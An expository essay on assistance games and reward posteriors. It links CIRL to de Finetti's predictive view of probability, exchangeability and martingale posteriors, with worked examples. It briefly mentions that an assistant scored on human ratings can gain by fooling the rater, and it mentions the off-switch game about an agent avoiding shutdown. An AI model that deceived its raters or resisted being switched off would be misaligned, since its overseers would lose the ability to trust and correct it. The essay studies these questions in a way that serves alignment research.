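# Reading an AI's uncertainty about reward as a forecast of human responses

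## What a reward posterior is and why its subject is in doubt

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task when only the person knows what counts as success. The two share one reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The machine, or agent, represents its uncertainty about this rule as a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which it updates as it observes the person's behaviour. The updated distribution is its reward posterior. Small reward posteriors are easy to compute, but it is much harder to say what their probabilities refer to, because many people doubt that a person has a reward function for the agent to find.

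### The game

The model responds to a practical difficulty with giving machines goals. A goal that a designer writes down will usually leave something out, and an agent that pursues it hard enough will reach a case it doesn't cover. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of methods by which agents learn to maximise reward, gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets to tell it when to stop. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed leaving the goal open instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) presents his proposal as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

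Fern and co-authors published an early formal version in 2014, which treated the person as part of the agent's surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player. It changed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, in two ways. First, an agent that has watched someone want coffee every morning should bring the coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who knows that the agent is watching may act so as to teach it, whereas the older method assumed that people act as though alone.

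A game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the two actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a starting distribution over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ that can make later rewards count for less. Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and of θ, the parameter that fixes which reward function is in force. The person sees θ and the agent does not. At each step both act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards:

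E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

The agent cannot see θ or, in the original game, the rewards as they come in, so it has to average over the possibilities. It is still trying to raise the person's actual reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. An assistant scored on ratings can gain by fooling the rater, and they argue that scoring it on the hidden reward prevents this.

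Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players always have an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the agent's posterior. The posterior contains everything the agent has learned from the history of play that matters for acting well.

Later work has extended the model. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round, but only along a sequence fixed before play starts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to assistants built on language models, with θ as a plain-language description of the user's intent.

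### From one choice to a posterior

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and an agent make office supplies. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip to the person, and 1 − θ is the value of a staple. The person moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The agent then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

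The agent starts with a prior that treats every value of θ as equally likely. It also needs a response model, an assumed link from the reward function to what the person does. Suppose the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, two paperclips whenever it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the agent sees two staples, it rules out every value from 1/3 upwards, and its posterior is uniform over the rest, with a mean of 1/6. Since it will learn nothing more before the game ends, it does best to act as though θ were equal to that mean. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, against 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for the paperclips, so it makes staples. Without the observation, the mean would have been 1/2 and the agent would have made the mixed batch, worth 50 against 45 for either alternative.

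Real people slip, and a response model with no room for mistakes breaks down at the first odd choice. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice formula, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set C is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

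The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and the coefficient β represents how rational they are. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, so a choice carries no information. As β approaches infinity, the person always picks a best option, so each choice rules out any reward function under which another option was better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Luce's 1959 work, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of human decisions.

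This example applies the formula to the office-supplies game with β = 2 and, to keep the arithmetic short, only two candidate values of θ. If θ is 1/4, two staples are worth 1.5 to the person, a mixed pair 1 and two paperclips 0.5, and the formula gives choice probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If θ is 3/4, the figures for two staples and two paperclips are swapped. When the person makes two staples, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of that choice given that θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

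| Candidate | Prior | Chance of two staples | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| θ = 1/4 (prefers staples) | 50% | 67% | 88% |
| θ = 3/4 (prefers paperclips) | 50% | 9% | 12% |

The agent can use the same numbers to forecast the person's next choice. It averages the choice probabilities under the two candidate rewards, weighting each by its posterior probability. It then expects two staples with probability 60 per cent, a mixed pair with 24 per cent and two paperclips with 16 per cent. These probabilities, averaged over the unknown reward, are its predictive distribution for the person's next response.

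The formula also covers behaviour that does not look like choosing. Jeon and colleagues treat a push on a robot's arm as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Pressing the off switch becomes a choice between what the robot was about to do and its standing still from then on, so a press counts as evidence for reward functions on which the robot's plan was bad. (Whether the agent would leave the switch alone is the question behind the off-switch game, a one-round assistance game in which it may act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.)

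A posterior depends as much on the response model as on the data. In the office-supplies game, one prior and one observation can give three different posteriors. If the agent assumes that the person just makes whatever is worth most at that moment, two staples rule out only values of θ above 1/2, whereas the earlier model ruled out everything from 1/3 up. A person who expects the agent to learn from the choice has reason to behave differently again. With θ at 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. But two staples would lead the agent to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person does better to give up the 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that in the best equilibrium the person makes a mixed pair whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, so two staples then imply that θ is below 41/92.

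The difference can decide whether the agent helps at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes an agent that helps to build one of two block shapes. Placing a block at the side is the only right next move for the first shape and one of two right moves for the second. If the agent gives the first shape a prior probability b and assumes that the person works as though alone, a side move can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the agent takes the person to be. When b is under 1/3, the result stays under 1/2, and the agent completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. The paper proves that in a certain class of games, an agent can identify the goal in a single step if it expects the person to choose moves partly for what they convey.

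The rules of the game don't specify how a real person will respond, so designers have to choose a response model. Laidlaw and colleagues got their most useful assistants from a model that combined planning with imitation of human players. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* gives its assistant a fixed model of the user, deliberately different from the simulated users in the tests.

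### What the probabilities are about

In all these examples θ has a true value, because the rules specify one. In the Minecraft game, θ is a house plan that the program picks from a collection, and anyone can later compare what the agent built with that plan. For a real person, no one has picked a θ to compare against.

When asked on the podcast AXRP how realistic it is to assume that a person starts out knowing a fixed θ, Hadfield-Menell called the assumption wrong but perhaps useful. He offered two interpretations of θ. It could be something like a welfare function in the moral philosopher's sense, which might well stay fixed, but its connection with behaviour could be incredibly complicated, and the person may not be able to see it. Or θ could be how someone feels from day to day, which fits the usual assumptions about behaviour better but does not stay fixed.

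Others doubt that θ always stands for something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They still expect stable preferences where one answer is plainly better than another. But when they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with the system that is trying to satisfy them.

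The noisy-choice formula cannot represent the absence of a preference. If someone with no preference answers the agent's questions, the formula yields a low β or a spread-out posterior, and either one describes a real reward about which the agent has little information. Benavoli and colleagues prove something similar about people who must choose between options they cannot compare. These people may choose differently on different occasions, and to the agent they look like people who have a complete ranking and make mistakes in applying it. Spizzirri (2025) makes the general point in *The Specification Trap* that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one, and that assistance games cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty.

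Practitioners can leave open whether people really have a reward function. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* starts from the premise that they do, or that it is reasonable to model them as if they did. Either premise is enough for training a system, but the difference matters for interpreting a posterior. If the person really has one of the two reward functions, the 88 per cent in the table is a degree of belief in a hidden fact, and the person either prefers staples or does not, even if nobody can ever check. If there is no such fact, the agent still makes staples because of the figure and uses it to derive a 60 per cent forecast, which the person's next choice would test, but it is unclear what the 88 per cent is about.

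One answer, the predictive reading, is that the reward posterior was only ever about the person's responses. This follows the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that a distribution over an unobservable parameter is only a device for predicting what people can observe. The agent calculates and acts exactly as before, and only the description of what it is doing changes.

Opponents of that reading hold that a reward function contains more than any forecast of responses. They say the agent uses it to work out what would be good for the person, even when the person would choose badly or will never respond. In their view, a complete list of predicted responses would not settle what is good for the person.

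If the agent has only a forecast of human responses, its designers could also change it to act on that forecast directly, by taking the action it expects a human overseer to rate highest after consideration. This approval-directed agent no longer aims at a hidden reward, and its incentives may differ from those of the agent in an assistance game.

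## De Finetti's argument that parameters serve only to predict observations

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) held that a probability is only someone's degree of belief. Yet statisticians use coin tosses to estimate the coin's unknown probability of heads. On de Finetti's view, it is hard to see whose belief this probability could be, or how it could be unknown. He resolved this by showing that a person can do everything the statistician does by forecasting the tosses alone.

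### Bets that someone can settle

Frank Ramsey, in Cambridge, arrived at the same idea of probability independently in the 1920s. He and de Finetti both measured a degree of belief by betting, as Gillies (2000) explains in *The subjective theory*. A person names a price for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens, without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If she names 0.60 for rain tomorrow, her probability of rain is 60 per cent. De Finetti had his students price Italian football results this way and invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

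If the same person also names 0.60 for a dry day, someone can sell her both tickets for 1.20. The pair pays exactly 1, so she loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Prices that rule out such a guaranteed loss are called coherent, and Ramsey and de Finetti showed that coherent prices are exactly the ones that obey the standard rules of probability.

If the ticket pays on something nobody can ever find out, the bet will never be settled. No combination of prices can then lose money, so the test cannot separate coherent prices from incoherent ones. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, takes this to be why de Finetti allowed probabilities only for events that someone could verify. De Finetti thought of probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty, and a probability for an event nobody can check is no use for that.

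De Finetti also drew on physics. In *La prévision* (1937), he recalled that people had once thought it perfectly clear what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein then described how one would establish this with light signals, and the old notion failed. De Finetti concluded that a notion is an empty word until someone can say how to verify statements that use it. In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, Suppes connects this passage with the Italian pragmatist Giovanni Vailati, who had taken from Charles Peirce the rule that two assertions with the same consequences for experience are two ways of saying the same thing. De Finetti had already applied something like this rule to laws of nature in his essay *Probabilism* (1931). He wrote that a law keeps its whole practical value as a guide to forecasting, and that calling it true as well is meaningless.

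Berkovitz notes that de Finetti considered verification a vague notion with many degrees, and would accept highly theoretical or idealised checks. The make-up of an urn is easy to verify, because someone can tip out the balls and count them. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, points out that de Finetti contrasted the urn with a biased coin, which has nothing inside to count. De Finetti found the usual description of the coin's tosses, as independent events with a fixed but unknown probability, "nebulous and unsatisfactory".

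Many philosophers have read de Finetti as a behaviourist who defined a degree of belief as a disposition to bet, and they think his theory has all the faults of other attempts to define mental states by behaviour. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti used bets to measure opinions that people already had. De Finetti worried that people value money unevenly, and that a bettor may want to hide her real opinion from the bookmaker. Neither worry makes sense if the bet defines the opinion.

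De Finetti later replaced bets with a scoring rule. The forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone whose real opinion is 70 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 if she announces 70 per cent and 0.25 if she announces 90, and she minimises her expected penalty by announcing her real opinion. If betting had been the definition of probability, this change would have altered what probability is, and Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought it did. Berkovitz admits that some passages support the behaviourist reading, including one in which a person's choices reveal a value that is her probability "by definition", but that reading makes the change of method hard to explain.

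An instrumentalist does not have to give up parameters. In a 1974 preface, which the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles reprints in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti called the supposedly objective definitions of probability useless in themselves but good as auxiliary devices within his own theory.

### From forecasts to a parameter

To give parameters that role, de Finetti replaced the idea of an unknown probability with a judgement about observations, called exchangeability. A person judges a series of observations exchangeable if she considers every reordering of a sequence as probable as the original. For three coin tosses, she must give the same probability to each order of two heads and a tail, but she can give three heads a different probability. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, dates de Finetti's work on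 exchangeability to 1928–1930 and credits the idea with closing the gap between frequencies and degrees of belief.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, and it allows a forecaster to learn from earlier tosses of a coin. Someone who is sure that the tosses are independent, with a probability of one half for heads, will still give heads a probability of one half after a hundred heads in a row. Someone who judges the tosses only to be exchangeable can let each toss change her forecast of the next. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that this dependence reflects her incomplete information. She need not think that one toss physically influences another.

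A forecaster who has never heard of parameters is predicting the tosses of a bent coin. After n tosses with h heads, she gives heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). She starts at 1/2, then moves to 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. Her rule is a simple case of the rules for a Pólya sequence, as Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) call it in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities she gives to each outcome in turn.

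| Sequence | First toss | Second toss | Third toss | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| THH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The order of heads and tails does not affect a sequence's probability. Three heads have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, as do three tails, so she gives 1/4 to each possible number of heads from none to three. For any number of tosses, she considers every possible number of heads equally probable.

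De Finetti's representation theorem connects such forecasts with the statistician's parameter. Suppose someone treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 such that her probability for any particular sequence with h heads and t tails is

∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ μ(dθ), with θ running from 0 to 1.

The expression θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ is the probability of the sequence if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. Her forecasts therefore match those of a statistician who believes in a fixed but unknown probability θ and has μ as a prior.

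For the forecaster with the bent coin, μ is uniform. For two heads and a tail, the integral is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, as in the table. If the statistician sees those three tosses and applies Bayes' rule to the uniform prior, the posterior for θ is proportional to θ²(1 − θ), with a mean of 3/5. The forecaster's rule also gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 3/5 for the next toss. She never thought about θ or chose a prior, but both follow from her predictions. A more stubborn forecaster might use (h + 10)/(n + 20) instead. Her forecast after the same three tosses is only 12/23, or 52 per cent, and the corresponding prior is concentrated around one half. On this account, a prior summarizes how readily someone would change her forecasts.

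Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof in *De Finetti's Gambit*. Suppose the tosses begin a longer series of N tosses, and someone tells the forecaster how many heads the whole series contains. By exchangeability, every arrangement of those heads is equally probable to her, so the first few tosses are like balls drawn from an urn without being put back. With two heads in a series of four, the chance that the first two tosses are both heads is 2/4 × 1/3, or 1/6. Independent tosses of a fair coin would give 1/4. With 500 heads in a series of 1,000, the chance is 0.2497, and the difference disappears as N grows. The forecaster doesn't actually know the proportion of heads, so she averages over the possible proportions, and in the limit this average is de Finetti's integral. The parameter θ is thus the long-run proportion of heads, which is a fact about tosses.

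The proof requires an infinite series. Someone who draws both balls from a bag with one white and one black ball is certain to get one of each. The two orders are equally probable, so her probabilities are exchangeable, but any mixture of independent draws with a common distribution gives some chance of two balls of the same color. According to *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025), exchangeable observations hardly differ from such draws when the sequence is infinite, but may differ vastly when it is finite. This is awkward for someone who accepts only checkable events, since nobody will ever see an infinite series. Schwarz's version requires slightly less, namely that the forecaster puts no upper bound on the length of the series and that learning its length would not change her forecasts of the early tosses.

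De Finetti intended the theorem to account for probabilities that look like plain facts. Gillies's examples are a die that has passed every test of balance and a uranium isotope whose chance of decaying within a year anyone can calculate from a physics textbook. Ramsey accepted such probabilities as a second, objective kind. De Finetti insisted that they too were beliefs, and that people agree on them because they have seen similar evidence. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the first forecaster puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 70.0 per cent, and the stubborn one puts it at 69.6. When everyone's forecasts are this close, the probability looks like a property of the coin.

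Gillies found de Finetti's extreme subjectivism unacceptable and concluded that objective probabilities do seem to exist, according to *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), a blogger's summary of the chapter. De Finetti's account also doesn't guarantee that people will agree. Berkovitz acknowledges that some differences between people's starting opinions survive any amount of updating on shared evidence, and that these people may then agree only if someone rethinks those opinions.

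Schwarz defends a less strict version of de Finetti's programme. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms have written that nothing is lost if we do without objective chance. Schwarz objects that a strict follower of de Finetti could not even say that radium atoms have a half-life. He proposes treating μ as a person's belief about chance and extending her probabilities to combinations of chances and outcomes. When she calls a coin biased towards heads, she expresses a forecast that favours heads and would hardly change after a few tails. She can also deny that the coin's chances would change if she changed her mind, because nothing in her forecasts implies that they would. This proposal preserves most of what people ordinarily say about chance, but it does not supply the physical quantity that Gillies thinks exists.

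### When order matters

Critics also object that exchangeability reintroduces the hidden mechanism. They see no reason for anyone to think the order of the tosses uninformative unless she already believes that the coin has the same chance of heads every time.

Schwarz supports the complaint with an example in a blog post, *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* Suppose the first twenty tosses alternate perfectly, starting with heads. Most people would now expect heads. A forecaster with exchangeable probabilities cannot use the pattern, because her forecast depends only on how many heads and tails there were, in this case ten of each. The rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives 11/22, or one half, and it would still give one half after a thousand perfect alternations. Anyone who would come to expect heads because of the pattern did not have exchangeable probabilities to begin with.

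De Finetti also proposed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, for cases in which order matters to some extent. The forecaster sorts the observations into classes and treats order as uninformative only within each class. If she tosses a bent coin and a new coin alternately, swapping two results of the bent coin does not change her probability for the series, but swapping a result of the bent coin with one of the new coin can. The corresponding representation theorem yields one parameter for each class and a joint prior over the parameters, so she can still learn about one coin from tosses of the other.

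A related condition allows for patterns over time by grouping tosses according to the toss before. The sequences HHTHT and HTHHT both begin with heads and contain one step from heads to heads, two from heads to tails and one from tails to heads, so she gives them the same probability. She now has two parameters, the chance of heads after a head and the chance of heads after a tail. In the alternating series, heads has followed tails nine times out of nine, so if she applies the earlier rule to tosses that follow tails, she gives heads a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent, on the next toss. Fortini and Petrone review similar theorems for regression, for series in which each observation depends on the last, and for networks.

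Schwarz doubts that a weaker symmetry is enough. A sensible person who watches an unfamiliar series is unsure whether it is random, whether each outcome depends on the previous one, or whether it follows some fixed pattern. Her probabilities mix all these possibilities, and such a mixture has no interesting symmetry. As a repair, he suggests that she set aside a finite list of patterned sequences and treat the others as the theorem requires. Removing the list does no harm, since independent tosses have probability zero of following any one pattern forever. She then counts as undecided between various patterns and various chances.

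In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz gives up the claim that an ideal reasoner would have symmetrical beliefs and argues that a limited one can hardly avoid them. Fifty coin tosses can come out in about 1.1 quadrillion ways, and nobody can store a separate probability for each. A suitable distribution over θ takes only two stored numbers, and the reasoner updates it after each toss by adding 1 to one of those numbers. Schwarz conjectures that human brains do something similar, and that chances seem real to us because of how we store information. If he is right, people think in terms of hidden chances first and derive their forecasts from them, which concedes a good deal to the critics. He still denies that this habit is evidence that the chances exist.

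Others defend the judgement of exchangeability itself. In Fortini and Petrone's example, someone draws balls from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown to her. De Finetti's formula gives her the same probabilities as if an experimenter had first picked the composition at random, although no one did. The formula describes how she uses information, not how the balls got into the urn. Berkovitz similarly says the symmetry is in the forecaster's mind, though her beliefs about symmetries in the objects often prompt it. De Finetti wrote in his 1974 preface that a physical symmetry matters to probability only if it leads someone to assign equal probabilities.

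These replies show that a person can judge observations exchangeable without mentioning a mechanism, but not that people often have any other reason for the judgement. De Finetti could accept this because he did not expect anyone to keep a judgement whatever happened. He distinguished updating an opinion by Bayes' rule from revising it, which means dropping the earlier probabilities because they now look careless. "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" he told his students. A forecaster surprised by perfect alternation can therefore abandon exchangeability. De Finetti gave no rule for when to do so, and on Berkovitz's reading he thought no mechanical rule could determine this.

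### The observations still missing

The representation theorem derives a prior from forecasts, but it doesn't explain what uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, answer that it is uncertainty about the observations not yet seen. They rely on a result that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949, which implies that someone who had the whole infinite sequence of observations could calculate θ exactly. Her uncertainty about θ therefore comes entirely from her uncertainty about the observations she is missing.

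Their example uses measurements that follow a bell curve with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They generated ten measurements with θ set to 2. The resulting posterior is a bell curve with mean 1.84 and variance 1/11, so its standard deviation is about 0.30. A textbook would present the 0.30 as uncertainty about the hidden value of θ.

Fong and colleagues obtain the same spread without looking at the posterior curve. They forecast an eleventh measurement, draw a random value from the forecast and update as if they had observed it. A value of 3.04 raises the posterior mean to 1.94, while a value of 0.64 lowers it to 1.74. They then forecast a twelfth measurement from the updated posterior, and continue until they have added 1,000 invented measurements to the ten real ones. Each value moves the mean less than the one before, so the mean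 settles. When they start again from the same ten measurements, the invented values differ and the mean settles somewhere else. Over many runs, the final means form a curve very close to the original posterior. By the end of each run, the posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so almost all of the original 0.30 has become variation between possible sequences of future measurements. Doob's theorem implies that the match is exact in the limit.

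The means settle because they form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value is always the current one. The forecast for the eleventh measurement is centred on the current mean, 1.84, so the expected new mean is also 1.84. A forecaster who expected her estimate to rise after the next measurement would have reason to raise it now. Doob proved that a martingale of this kind converges.

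On this account, a parameter is a quantity that anyone could calculate from the full set of observations. De Finetti thought parameters metaphysical, but he could accept one defined this way. Doob's theorem, however, holds only for identifiable parameters, those that unlimited observations would determine. Suppose the mean of the measurements is a + b, the sum of two unknown numbers. Endless data would determine the sum but not a or b separately. However long the simulation runs, the posterior for a stays spread out, and the remaining spread comes from the prior. A person's beliefs about a can therefore include content that no forecast of these measurements reveals. By de Finetti's standard, that extra content is meaningless until someone names an observation that depends on a.

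Fong and colleagues then drop the prior altogether. The statistician chooses a forecasting rule directly, simulates the missing data and calculates the quantity she wants, such as a median, from the completed dataset. They call the distribution of the results a martingale posterior. The rule must make the simulated runs settle. Fong and colleagues ensure this mainly by requiring that, given the data so far, her forecast is the same for every future observation. All exchangeable forecasts meet this condition, and so do some others. Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2024), in *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty*, extend the method to the choice between models. They pick the model that currently fits best, draw an observation from it, add this to the data and pick again. A model's probability is the share of runs that end on it. In one experiment, they did 1,000 runs, each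 adding 2,500 simulated observations to the same 100 real ones.

Several statisticians had already put prediction first. In 1965 Harry Roberts treated the prior and the likelihood (the assumed link from parameter to data) as intermediate tools for producing forecasts. Seymour Geisser argued for decades that statisticians should make inferences about observable quantities instead of parameters. Philip Dawid wrote in 1984 that the purpose of statistical inference is to make probability forecasts one after another, not to express information about parameters. His later position paper, *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, draws on both de Finetti and the philosopher Karl Popper, which is surprising because Popper required scientific theories to risk refutation, while de Finetti denied that any result could refute a probabilistic theory.

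Fortini and Petrone describe a renewed interest in the approach and connect it with machine learning, where prediction is often the main aim and parameters may have no clear interpretation. They show that some algorithms that make successive forecasts without an explicit prior behave like Bayesian forecasting methods for observations that become exchangeable in the long run. They can therefore add a measure of uncertainty to an algorithm that lacked one.

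Berti and colleagues describe the trade-offs of forecasting without a prior. The forecaster assigns probabilities only to things that someone can observe, and she can decide on each forecast when she comes to it. But a good forecasting rule may be as hard to find as a good prior, and it is usually difficult to check that a rule makes the data exchangeable. If it does, using the rule is equivalent to using a prior, since such rules and priors correspond one to one.

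## The view that rereading the posterior changes nothing the agent does

The best argument for the predictive reading takes the correspondence between forecasting rules and priors and applies it to rewards. If each reward posterior matches exactly one set of forecasts of what a person will say and do, the agent can use either and act the same way. Someone who accepts this can keep every calculation in the assistance game without claiming that people have reward functions in their heads.

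### Tea or coffee

An agent makes drinks for a person who wants either tea or coffee. It starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person wants tea. In its response model, the person, when asked, names the wanted drink nine times in ten and the other drink otherwise. The agent therefore expects the answer "tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The person answers "coffee". Someone who wants tea says this with probability 0.1 and someone who wants coffee with probability 0.9, so the two hypotheses now have weights of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing the first by their sum gives a posterior of 0.143 for tea. The predicted probability that the next answer is "tea" falls to 0.143 × 0.9 + 0.857 × 0.1 = 0.214.

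The translation also works backwards. Whatever the agent has heard so far, its forecast of "tea" is 0.1 plus 0.8 times its posterior for tea, so subtracting 0.1 from the forecast and dividing the result by 0.8 gives the posterior.

| Answers so far | Posterior for "wants tea" | Forecast that the next answer is "tea" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Tea | 0.931 | 0.845 |
| Coffee | 0.143 | 0.214 |
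| Coffee, tea | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Coffee, coffee | 0.018 | 0.115 |

This backward step takes the figure of nine in ten from the response model, which is a claim about how wants lead to answers. A strict follower of de Finetti would rather start from forecasts alone, and forecasts of longer runs make this possible. The agent gives a probability of 0.58 to one answer of "tea", 0.49 to two in a row and 0.4378 to three in a row. An outsider who knows these three numbers, and knows that the agent considers only two possible long-run shares of "tea" answers, can calculate that the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the outsider has forecasts for runs of every length, de Finetti's theorem removes the need to assume that there are only two shares.

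On the predictive reading, "wants tea" is shorthand for "would answer 'tea' 90 per cent of the time in the long run". Twenty answers are almost always enough to show which drink the person wants, because on either hypothesis the unwanted drink would win or tie the count only about seven times in a million. The agent's 0.6 probability that the person wants tea is therefore almost exactly its probability that "tea" will win a count of the next twenty answers, and anyone can check whether "tea" wins by asking twenty times.

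The reward posterior corresponds to forecasts of whole series of responses, so a forecast of the next answer alone would not be enough. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, when nobody yet knows which side. Both have an even chance of heads on the next toss, but seeing that toss would reveal every later result for the second coin, while the chance of heads for the fair coin would stay even. Similarly, an agent that treated answers as independent, each with a 0.58 probability of being "tea", would give two "tea" answers a probability of 0.336 instead of 0.49, and it would never learn anything about the person.

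### From forecasts to actions

Suppose a drink is worth 1 to the person if it is the one they want and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of serving tea is then the posterior probability that they want tea. Before any answer, the agent does best to serve tea, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.4 for coffee. After one answer of "coffee", it does best to serve coffee, at 0.857 against 0.143. An agent that stores only forecasts subtracts 0.1 from each forecast, divides by 0.8 and gets the same figures. It serves tea whenever its forecast of "tea" is above one half.

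The agents also agree on when to ask. If the agent serves tea at once, it expects 0.6. If it asks first, it has a 0.58 chance of hearing "tea" and then serving tea worth 0.931, and a 0.42 chance of hearing "coffee" and then serving coffee worth 0.857. The average is 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than 0.3. The forecasting agent gets this figure by predicting the answer and how each possible answer would change its later predictions. An agent that treated the answers as independent would expect no benefit from asking. Cai and colleagues find a similar failure in decision methods that draw a single next outcome from the forecast and act on it. The losses of these methods can keep growing in proportion to time, until much simpler algorithms do better.

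The general argument uses the theorem of Doob behind the work of Fong and colleagues. If the parameter θ is identifiable, a complete record of responses Y₁, Y₂, … fixes its value, so there is a rule T that calculates θ from the record. For any action a,

E[ R(a; θ) | past responses ] = E[ R(a; T(Y₁, Y₂, …)) | past responses ]

The left side is the usual expected reward. The right side is an average over the possible continuations of the person's responses, weighted by their forecast probabilities. The two sides are equal for every action, so the same action is best on both.

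Cai and colleagues turned this reasoning into a working method for problems such as recommending news articles, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only the outcome of that action. They represent the problem as a table with a row for each action and a column for each round. Each cell holds the outcome the agent would see if it took that action in that round. At each round the agent fills in the missing cells one at a time, drawing each value from its forecast given the cells already filled. It takes the action with the best average in the completed table, then discards the invented values and records the real outcome. The method has no hidden parameter. If the forecasts are correct, its average loss per round, compared with always taking the best single action, is at most √(k ln k / 2n) for k actions and n rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds,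 this is about 0.11. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the method to agents whose choices depend on circumstances, which fit a whole policy to the completed data.

These results cover an easier case than the assistance game. In Cai and colleagues' problems, the reward is a fixed, known function of what the agent sees, such as a click. The drinks agent sees answers but never a reward, so it needs a formula for computing a drink's worth from forecasts of answers.

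*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an exact condition for when such a formula exists. It uses predictive state representations, a kind of model that Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2001. As *Predictive State Representations* (2012) explains, these models describe a system by predictions about the outcomes of possible experiments on it, without using hidden states. For each experimental outcome, Baisero and Amato list its probability in every hidden state of the original problem. They prove that expected rewards are a weighted sum of forecasts exactly when each action's rewards, listed across the same hidden states, are a weighted sum of those probability lists.

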